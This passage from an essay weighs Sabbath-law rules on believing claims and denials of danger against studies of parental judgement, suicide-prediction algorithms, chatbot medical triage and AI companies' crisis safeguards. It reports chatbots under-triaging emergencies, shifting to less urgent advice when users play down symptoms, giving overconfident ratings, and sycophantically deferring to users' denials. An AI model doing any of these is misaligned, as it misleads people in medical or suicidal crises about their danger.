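To compare claims of danger with denials, researchers must also question people who think nothing is wrong. Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues did this at a children's emergency department in northern Finland in *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (2026). Parents of 2,375 children answered up to 36 questions before a doctor saw the child. The researchers then checked the records for severe illness, defined broadly to include more than a day in hospital, fluids through a drip, or surgery. By that definition, 567 children (23.9%) were severely ill, though only 28 went to intensive care.

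The last four columns of this table apply the two formulas to their results:

| Parent's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | "Yes" multiplies the odds by | "No" multiplies the odds by | Chance of severe illness after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am moderately or very worried | 91.0% | 17.5% | 1.1 | 0.51 | 26% | 14% |
| My child is exceptionally ill | 55.7% | 67.7% | 1.7 | 0.65 | 35% | 17% |
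| My child is particularly ill or something is seriously wrong | 49.4% | 72.7% | 1.8 | 0.70 | 36% | 18% |
| My child pays less attention to me than usual | 17.8% | 89.1% | 1.6 | 0.92 | 34% | 22% |

Parents' worry is almost useless as a warning sign of severe illness. Among parents who had brought a child to hospital, more than four in five of those whose child wasn't severely ill were worried too. Lack of worry was rare but more informative, because the odds of severe illness were then about half as high. On this question, a parent's denial of danger is better evidence than a claim of danger, whereas the rabbis assumed the opposite about patients.

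The order changes when parents are asked the more demanding question of whether something is seriously wrong. A yes raises the odds by a factor of 1.8, and a no lowers them by a smaller factor. A patient who still asks for food after being reminded that it is Yom Kippur is more like a parent who says something is seriously wrong than one who is only worried.

So denials are not, as a general rule, weaker evidence than claims, but Yannai's ruling does not depend on such a rule. By the earlier calculation, a patient's denial would have to cut the odds of danger to about a twentieth of their previous value before fasting became the better choice. The most reassuring answer in the Finnish table cuts the odds of severe illness only to about half, leaving a 14% chance. A parent's "no" is evidence of safety, but far too weak on its own to justify sending a child home. If patients' denials are about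 as informative, doubt about the danger is enough to explain why a doctor's warning prevails over them.

The comparison is limited because it involved parents rather than patients, and because staff were too busy to offer the questionnaire for most of the 8,500 children who came to the department in those two years. The researchers also left out 45 children who needed immediate treatment. These were presumably among the easiest for a parent to recognise as ill, so including them might have improved the parents' figures.

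Pöyry and colleagues also trained software to predict hospital admission from all the answers. The most useful answer was the parent's opinion of whether the child needed treatment, ahead of any symptom. Adding the specific questions about feeding, crying and playing improved the prediction very little. Parents seem to have formed an overall impression that was more informative than the separate observations they could report in a questionnaire. The daughter would then find it hard to justify her alarm to a doctor who asked for reasons, even if she was right.

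### Predicting suicide

Even a very good test can be wrong nearly every time it warns of a rare event. Suppose that 100,000 people leave psychiatric hospitals and that 500 of them, or 0.5%, will die by suicide within a year. A test that catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags only 5% of the others will flag 450 people who will die by suicide that year and 4,975 who won't. About eleven of every twelve warnings will be wrong because the group wrongly flagged at 5% is so much larger than the group at risk.

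Existing tools are much less sensitive than this. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined the results of 53 studies with 35 million records between them. In the studies that followed a whole group of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who didn't. Here is how both tests would sort the same 100,000 people:

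| Test and result | Will die by suicide | Will not | Chance of suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test, flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| Imaginary test, not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 0.05% |
| Typical algorithm, flagged | 225 | 4,975 | 4.3% |
| Typical algorithm, not flagged | 275 | 94,525 | 0.29% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms aren't accurate enough to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They found the algorithms no better than the older checklists, which guidelines in several countries already advise against using for that purpose. They would prefer that every patient treated for self-harm have their needs assessed and get proper care afterwards.

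The 4,975 false alarms are a serious problem for a hospital with few beds, but for Sabbath law it is worse that 275 people would die after the algorithm had called them low-risk. People in the low-risk group have a nearly three-in-a-thousand chance of dying within the year, above the one-in-a-thousand threshold. Only the imaginary test brings this group's risk below the threshold.

The brother can't decide what to do on Friday night from a one-year risk. Even a flagged patient's 4.3% averages about 1 in 8,400 per day, and the risk isn't spread evenly over the year. Spittal and colleagues cite figures showing that about a third of self-harm cases in the first year after people leave a psychiatric hospital occur in the first four weeks. Most of the algorithms also rely on hospital records, insurance claims and national registers, which don't include what a woman told her brother an hour ago.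 That conversation is the evidence that her risk tonight differs from her risk on other nights.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction. Their 2025 review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, covers 167 statistical models and identifies five that performed well when tested on new groups of people. They argue that dismissing such tools leaves services relying on clinicians' subjective judgment alone. But only 14 of the 167 models had been tested this way, and the reviewers rated every study that developed a model as having a high risk of bias.

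The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, partly because Spittal and colleagues averaged over many algorithms, good and bad, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked for the best ones. They also judged models by different criteria. A model can rank patients well, usually giving higher scores to those who die than to those who don't, even though most of the patients with the highest scores don't die. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also checked for *calibration*, which means that about 2% of the people given a 2% risk go on to harm themselves. A rabbi comparing a patient's risk with a threshold would need calibration above all, but researchers had tested it for only 9% of the models when they built them.

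Neither review measured how well psychiatrists assess risk without such tools, or how much a patient's own statement adds. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded studies of unaided clinical judgment. The checklists' poor record gives some support to Sternbuch's complaint that professional assessments of suicide risk are often speculation, but the reviews don't show whether an experienced psychiatrist who knows the patient does better.

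When an algorithm doesn't flag someone, the odds of suicide fall only to about 0.6 of what they were, so its reassurance is as weak as a parent's. In the earlier table, a doctor's denial of danger was assumed to divide the odds by 30. That may be fair for a doctor who has examined a man's heart before a fast, but it looks far too generous for suicide. In that table, a patient who denied need, with one doctor warning and another reassuring, had a 0.07% chance of danger and fasted. If the reassuring doctor were no better than these algorithms, the chance would be about 1.2%, and the patient would count as in danger under the same formula. Karo's rule that two denials outweigh one warning is therefore a poor guide to a suicide threat, though it may suit a fever.

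### Chatbots and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers medical questions from the public. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within weeks (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, then compared the chatbot's 960 answers with doctors' judgments of how urgent each case was. The chatbot's advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, an error known as under-triage.

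ChatGPT recognised emergencies that most people would recognise, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it missed others, including the early stages of respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. These patients can still be talking normally a few hours before they are critically ill.

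The chatbot overestimated the urgency of trivial complaints even more often than it underestimated emergencies. Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* reports that it sent 64.8% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor unnecessarily, including someone who had had a sore throat for three days. It performed best on moderately urgent cases, and its errors at both extremes leaned toward moderate urgency. Advice to see a doctor in the next day or two wastes an appointment for the patient with the sore throat and may be fatal for the diabetic, though it sounds prudent in both cases.

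OpenAI replied that people are meant to use the chatbot in a conversation, with follow-up questions, and not to judge it on one answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes the related objection that the test resembled an exam. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the facts in the message, ask no questions, and state its confidence as a number. The paper tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in this format and as ordinary messages from patients, and then repeated the original test more closely.

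In the closer repetition, the models did slightly worse when they could answer in their own words. They did best when they read an ordinary patient's message and then had to choose a category. The wording of the original test may therefore account for some of the 52%, but free conversation isn't an obvious fix. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions still stands, since a question about thirst or breathing might well have revealed the danger, but only if the chatbot asked it and a frightened person stayed to answer.

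Chatbots did much better on psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 test with 112 written cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 410 emergency presentations (5.6%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate help. Over the whole test they erred toward too much urgency, which is the preferable error under Sabbath law, but missing 5.6% of emergencies is still a lot when the emergency may be a suicide.

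The 52% and 5.6% figures come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better chatbots recognise psychiatric danger than physical danger. The psychiatric test covered 15 models instead of one product and gave them instructions explaining the levels of urgency. More importantly, every message in it contained all the facts needed to reach the right answer, whereas a person in crisis may write only that she can't sleep. Both tests date from the first months of 2026. Newer models may do better on the same written cases, but they would still lack any facts a user left out.

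### Playing down the symptoms

When a message played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health's advice would shift toward less urgent care were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates, even though the underlying medical facts hadn't changed. This is the chatbot's most revealing error for a law about whom to believe, because a doctor who applied Yannai's rule would give a denial very little weight once other signs pointed to danger.

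Diabetic ketoacidosis shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the father has been vomiting since morning, is breathing fast, and types that it is probably just something he ate. He has noticed evidence of danger without understanding it. His explanation is not evidence against ketoacidosis, because he would probably give the same one whether he had ketoacidosis or food poisoning. The Talmud credits a patient with knowing his own bitterness, but not its cause, and a good listener would take the father's symptoms seriously and discount his explanation.

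The same test included users with thoughts of suicide. A message directing them to crisis help appeared for some and not for others, with no consistent pattern. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' own hospital, presents the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product. An inconsistent safeguard may be worse than one that appears too often, since a user who sees no crisis message could take its absence as a judgment that she is safe.

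Users also can't rely on the confidence a chatbot expresses. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies. Shneur Zalman's rules for unsure doctors depend on advisers who can tell when they don't know. An "I don't know" would have been enough for the family to feed the father, but a chatbot that almost always rates its confidence as high will rarely give that answer.

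## Whose risk estimate an AI system should follow

Even a chatbot that never missed an emergency would sometimes disagree with the person typing, or with that person's doctor. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance whose estimate of the danger should count. Disagreements could arise in three conversations on a Friday night:

- The father writes that something is badly wrong in his chest and that he needs an ambulance. From his description, the model (the program that writes the chatbot's answers) rates a strained muscle as most likely.
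- A woman writes that her calf hurts and that a doctor told her this afternoon it was only a strain. She adds that climbing the stairs now leaves her breathless, and the model rates a blood clot as a real possibility.
- A man has spent an hour asking how to close his accounts, find a home for his dog and word a farewell to his brother. The model asks whether he is thinking of suicide, and he answers that he isn't.

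The model can advise these people, ask them questions or show them a helpline number. The company that runs it could also alert a relative or the police. Whom to believe depends partly on which of these responses is being considered.

### Four answers

One policy is to follow the user's estimate. He knows what he feels and much about his life that he hasn't typed, and he will live with the result. A company that overrode adults' accounts of themselves would do so in millions of private conversations, a power no doctor has ever had. This policy serves the father well, but it fails the man with the dog if he is hiding what he intends.

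Others think the model should defer to clinicians. A doctor can examine the patient, order tests, and be held accountable for mistakes. The model has only text, and it gets the doctor's opinion from a user who may have misunderstood it. But neither man has a clinician to defer to on Friday night, and the woman's doctor saw her before she became breathless.

Following the model's own estimate makes sense if the model can combine more knowledge than any one doctor has. Ben-Zakai gives a religious argument for trusting such software. Halakha often relies on a presumption about what is generally true, even when a single observer sees something that seems to contradict it. Ben-Zakai compares that observer to a doctor at the bedside who disagrees with a system built on many doctors' experience. The doctor has probably misread the case, so he should follow the system. But 73% of the medical staff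 Ben-Zakai surveyed sided with the doctor, and the thesis concludes that for now the software doesn't outrank even a single doctor. The argument also suits hospital software that has the patient's test results better than a chatbot that has only a few sentences from the patient.

The last policy is to act on any credible alarm, whoever raises it. This is closest to Sabbath law, in which a claim of danger usually outweighs a denial, and it doesn't require anyone to rank users, doctors and models. However, it produces many alarms, and someone has to bear the burden of the false ones.

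### When the user says it is an emergency

Sabbath law clearly treats the father's case as an emergency, because he says he needs help. A hundred doctors couldn't override that claim, so a model's guess that a muscle is the cause can't either. The principle of doubt leads to the same conclusion even if he has no special knowledge of his heart. The model should tell him to call an ambulance at once and leave any questions until he has called.

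His daughter shouldn't consult the chatbot first. Yeshivat Har Bracha teaches that people facing real danger on the Sabbath may not go and ask a rabbi first, and asking a chatbot can cause the same delay. Since she keeps the Sabbath, she would not normally touch her phone that day, so any worry serious enough to make her pick it up is reason enough to call an ambulance.

One part of the rule about patients doesn't apply well to AI users. A patient's request for food on Yom Kippur is strong evidence that he needs it, because he fears *karet*. But a user risks nothing by typing "this is an emergency", and some users will have learned that such words make a model more willing to help. This hardly matters if the user wants an ambulance for himself, but it does matter if he wants something that could hurt other people.

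Suppose the father writes instead that he will die unless the model finds his former wife's new address. The model can take the danger seriously and still refuse, because it can help him get emergency care without the address. Zafrani reasoned similarly that the ruined businessman's despair didn't entitle his sister to steal for him.

A critic could reply that sometimes only dangerous information will save the claimant, such as instructions for a risky procedure when no ambulance can reach him. If the risk falls on him alone, his case resembles that of the patient whose doctors say food will harm him, and the authorities disagree about that case. His claim is much weaker if the same instructions would let another user injure somebody else, because the model can't tell the two users apart.

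The limited number of ambulances raises another difficulty. Waitzman and Abramowitz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel*, describe AI systems already in use at the national ambulance service and several hospitals, and warn that ethical and legal safeguards have fallen behind. They see potential for AI to improve triage and ambulance dispatch. When the father eats on Yom Kippur, he doesn't deprive anyone else of food, but if a dispatcher gave priority to every caller who claimed an emergency, a man whose heart had stopped might wait behind a man with a pulled muscle. A dispatcher therefore can't accept every claim of need, as a chatbot can.

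### When a doctor has reassured the user

The woman's case seems to depend on whether the model counts as an expert. If it counts as a layman, the doctor's reassurance prevails under Shneur Zalman's rules. If it counts as an expert, there is one warning and one denial, so the danger is in doubt and people act. But if the woman also says she is fine because her doctor told her so, Karo would count two denials against one warning, and nobody would act.

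No rabbi appears to have published a ruling on whether an AI system's warning can establish danger on the Sabbath. Mann (2026), who answers questions for a Jerusalem institute that trains rabbis, addresses a related question in *AI for Halacha*. He calls AI "totally unreliable" as a guide to practical Jewish law, and considers it usually irresponsible for people who aren't scholars to rely on it. He asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but they differed about those on which authorities disagree. Mann accepts that machines may one day surpass people in applying the law. He would then trust them for settled law, but not for new or difficult cases, because Deuteronomy assigns those to human scholars.

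Mann's argument about human scholars concerns legal rulings, not medical warnings. A non-Jewish doctor has no authority to decide Jewish law, but Karo tells people to feed a patient on the doctor's word. Similarly, a rabbi could accept a machine's estimate that a clot is likely and decide for himself whether that likelihood is enough to justify breaking the Sabbath. Mann's complaint about reliability could still count against the machine, but people can test its reliability by comparing its warnings with what happens to patients.

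Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asked which principles of Jewish law should govern machines that act on their own. The Conservative movement's law committee approved that responsum by eighteen votes to none. *AI in Medicine*, an article in the Orthodox magazine *Jewish Action*, is closer to the woman's problem. It argues that doctors must save lives and give the best care they can, so if AI improves their care, using it responsibly may be a religious duty.

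The article also warns doctors against simply obeying the output. In one test, GPT-4 gave opposite recommendations about the same patient, depending on whether the prompt cast it as a physician or as an insurance reviewer. A label such as "low risk" can also reflect somebody's decision about how much risk is acceptable. People tend to trust computers too much, a habit known as automation bias. If a model predicts that a patient will die, the staff may treat him less actively, and he may die as a result. In Cedars-Sinai's *AI, Ethics and Spiritual Perspectives on Modern Medicine* (2026), Rabbi Jason Weiner similarly allows doctors to consider AI predictions but wants people to oversee them.

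Jewish Action also discusses who should speak for a patient who can't speak for himself. In an unpublished study from the University of Florida, relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly about 40% of the time and an AI system about 75%. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach thought that doctors ask the family because relatives are likely to know what the patient would want. If so, a more accurate AI prediction could override theirs. Moshe Feinstein implied that the patient would want whatever his family advised, since they care about him. On that view, the AI system's accuracy doesn't matter. The article leaves the final decision with those closest to the patient.

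Danger to life is more like the question as Auerbach understood it. Families consult doctors about danger because doctors know more, not because the patient loves them, so a machine more accurate than doctors would have a good claim to count as an expert. It would need a record of accuracy on the kind of case being assessed, just as a doctor has to know the particular illness.

The model can help the woman before anyone settles this question. Her doctor assessed a sore calf, and the breathlessness came later, so the model's warning doesn't contradict him. By Elyashiv's test, an opinion deserves weight if it rests on something the others haven't seen. The model should tell her that the breathlessness changes the assessment and that she needs emergency care now. If the doctor had known about the breathlessness when he reassured her, the warning would contradict him, but the model should still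 urge her to have someone examine her again tonight.

The opposite case is easier. If a doctor has told the woman to go to hospital and the model detects no danger, it shouldn't try to change her mind, because she could die if its reassurance is wrong, whereas a needless trip would only take up her evening.

### When the user denies thinking of suicide

Yannai wouldn't let the third man's denial override a doctor's warning, and Abbahu wouldn't let it override even a doctor's "I don't know". But no doctor is present here. Under Nachmanides' rule for internal wounds, a denial is accepted if nobody competent contradicts it, but that rule is a poor guide when the man's state of mind may be causing the denial.

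His questions may have an innocent explanation, since a man who is emigrating also closes accounts, finds a home for his dog and says goodbye to his brother. Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 account of how it handles such conversations that users' intentions are often ambiguous.

Since the man may be either emigrating or suicidal, the model can tell him which of his questions raised concern and ask again, directly. It can leave a helpline number on the screen whatever he answers. This barely inconveniences an emigrant, and a suicidal man may find it easier to answer truthfully the second time.

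A model may instead drop the subject because he seems to want that. Developers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Anthropic gave its late-2025 models older conversations in which Claude might already have been too agreeable, and the models corrected course in only 10% to 37% of those conversations. A sycophantic model gives the man's denial more weight than Yannai would, even though no one decided that it should.

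### What a false alarm costs

Breaking the Sabbath needlessly is a serious matter to a person who keeps it, but it injures nobody. A needless police visit can terrify a family or reveal a secret, and forced admission to a psychiatric ward takes away a person's freedom. So the threshold for sending police must be higher than the very low one at which Jewish law permits a telephone call on the Sabbath.

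Jewish law is more cautious about forcing treatment than about breaking the Sabbath. In rulings that Ben-Zakai collected, rabbis allow forced treatment only if it is known to be safe and effective and does not expose the patient to a greater physical or emotional danger than the one it removes. Some forbid it when doctors disagree. Breaking the Sabbath still requires some prospect that the treatment will work. Yeshivat Har Bracha's *Sick People and Saving Lives* permits it for an experimental drug that may well fail, but not when there is no substantive reason to think the drug might help.

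The formula for feeding the father can take these conditions into account. As before, *p* is the probability of danger and *L* is the loss if the person dies. Let *h* be the harm that a response does to someone who was safe, and *e* the share of deaths that it prevents. The expected benefit of responding is *peL* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*h*, so responding is better when

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *eL*).

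The figures below are invented, and the harm is a fraction of *L*:

| Response | Harm if needless | Share of deaths it prevents | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | One millionth | 1% | 0.01% |
| Alert a person the user chose | One ten-thousandth | 10% | 0.1% |
| Send police to the door | One two-hundredth | 20% | 2.4% |
| Admit the person by force | One twentieth | 30% | 14% |

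Suppose software scans a million users' conversations, and 1,000 of those users are in danger tonight. It flags 90% of those 1,000 and 5% of everyone else, which makes 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones. A flagged user therefore has a 1.8% chance of being in danger. That justifies giving the user a helpline number or alerting someone the user chose, but not sending the police.

Human reviewers can raise the share of alarms that are true. If they read the flagged conversations and pass on 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 720 true and 4,995 false alarms remain. The chance that a remaining user is in danger is then 12.6%, enough to send police but still not enough to admit anyone by force without an examination. But the reviewers have also dismissed 180 people who were in danger, and reading takes time. The software should therefore show all flagged users a helpline without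 waiting for a reviewer.

An AI system could use Waldenberg's distinction between present and future danger, which, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion, he based on several earlier authorities, including Moses Sofer. A remote chance that a user will harm himself tonight might justify alerting the person he chose. If a user mentions only that he has been depressed for years, the danger is mostly in the future, and on Waldenberg's view it would have to be likely before anyone acted.

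The formula already gives a death far more weight than a needless police visit, as defenders of acting on every alarm may demand because death is irreversible. But it leaves out the people who stop confiding in a chatbot because they have heard that a dark remark brings police, and those people may include some of the most endangered. If enough users stopped confiding, a policy of sending police could lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if every individual visit looked justified. Hoffmann had a similar reason for looking beyond the single case, though he feared that people would make too many threats, while here they may disclose too little.

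### One model, many conversations

Under Karo's rule, two doctors who warn of danger outweigh a hundred who don't. Two warnings from a chatbot that was asked the same question twice wouldn't count as the opinions of two doctors, because both answers come from the same training and the same message. If the answers differ, it is mostly because of chance in how the model chooses its words, not because of a second examination. Copies of one model should therefore count as a single opinion, however many of them agree.

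Doctors aren't fully independent of each other, but a second doctor can examine the patient again and has seen different patients. If one doctor fails to recognise a disease, some of his own patients suffer, whereas the same mistake by a popular model can affect everyone who describes the symptoms in a similar way. A model from another company gives a somewhat better second opinion than a second copy of the same model, though the two companies' models have probably learned from much of the same text.

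One advantage of the scale is that a chatbot's developers can count its errors across many conversations and correct a mistake everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a hundred doctors. In a Hebrew survey of rulings on saving life, the rabbi Uri Radman observes that rescue used to be a direct matter between rescuer and victim, but public services now carry it out. They work around the clock, prepare for emergencies that haven't happened yet, and plan from statistics as well as from the case at hand. A chatbot's developers are in a similar position, because each instruction they give the model is a policy for all its users.

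The claim that a chatbot is used to assess may also have come from the chatbot. If the woman reads in its answer that she probably has a clot, she may go to hospital and say she is certain she has one. Isserles tells people not to suspect that a patient is only repeating what a doctor told him. Under that ruling, the chatbot's guess would be treated as her own claim of need, which prevails over a hundred doctors. Repeated reassurance is more dangerous, because a father who only repeats what a chatbot told him may seem to his daughter to confirm it.

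Unlike a bedside conversation, a chat leaves a written record, which shows whether the woman mentioned breathlessness before or after the model asked about it. The model should ask what she feels before it names any disease, and give most weight to what she reported unprompted. When she arrives, hospital staff could ask her again what she feels.

Ben-Zakai reports two reasons rabbis have given for trusting doctors, and neither transfers easily to an AI system. A skilled professional won't ruin his own reputation, and people seldom lie about something that is likely to come out. A model has no livelihood to lose, though the company that sells it does. One authority doubted that the first reason covered a doctor who tells a patient to eat on Yom Kippur, because the warning couldn't be proved false even if the patient fasted and stayed well. A company's needless warnings usually go unnoticed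 too, while a missed danger may end in a lawsuit. This gives companies a motive to warn too often, like the overcautious doctors Melamed complains about.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do

The three companies' safeguard documents contain no general rule for choosing between a user's word and a doctor's. They describe software that checks for signs of a crisis and responses that mostly leave the next step to the user.

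OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an additional, optional safeguard for adults. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message explaining that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no details or transcript of the chat.

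Anthropic's protocol for Claude relies on a banner that directs users to a helpline. The company sets a low threshold for showing it, so it can appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help somebody else. If another person reports a concern about a user, Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is, but the protocol lists no step for alerting a relative or the emergency services. For medical emergencies, Anthropic tells users on its help page to contact emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room.

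Google's Gemini shows a crisis hotline that the user can call or text with one touch. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, say that this option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so a user who takes back what he wrote still sees the number. Yannai would treat his denial in roughly the same way. Google also trains Gemini to distinguish a user's subjective experience from objective fact instead of confirming false beliefs, and Jewish law limits the patient's authority in a similar way.

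| Company | What starts the response | What the user sees | Human review | Who else is alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated monitoring | Helplines, and a notice that the trusted contact may hear | Before any message to the trusted contact | The trusted contact, or a parent linked to a teenager's account |
| Anthropic | Automated detection, or a report about a user | A banner with helplines | None described for the banner | Nobody named |
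| Google | Gemini's recognition of a possible crisis | A one-touch hotline | None described | Nobody named |

All three companies give out a telephone number on fairly weak signs of danger, which is sensible because a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI requires stronger evidence, and the user's advance consent, before it tells another person. None of these documents deals with a case like the woman's, in which the user reports a doctor's reassurance. It is also hard for one program to inform users, listen sympathetically and guide them to outside help at once. Common Sense Media tested Claude with teenagers in mind and found that it doesn't always balance these roles well.

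If the man with the dog had named his brother as his trusted contact, the reviewers wouldn't need his agreement tonight, because he would have given it earlier, when he was presumably thinking more clearly. If he were only emigrating, messaging his brother by mistake would lead to an awkward conversation. But he can remove his brother from the settings at any time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether removing him during a review would stop the message. If he had named nobody, he would see only a helpline number, since the announcement describes no call to the police or an ambulance.

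An observant brother might have his phone switched off on a Friday night and not see OpenAI's message until the Sabbath ended. The siblings could prevent this by agreeing, when the brother accepts the role, that he will keep the phone on and look at it when it sounds. Jewish law would let him look if he thought there was a real chance that such a message would come that night.
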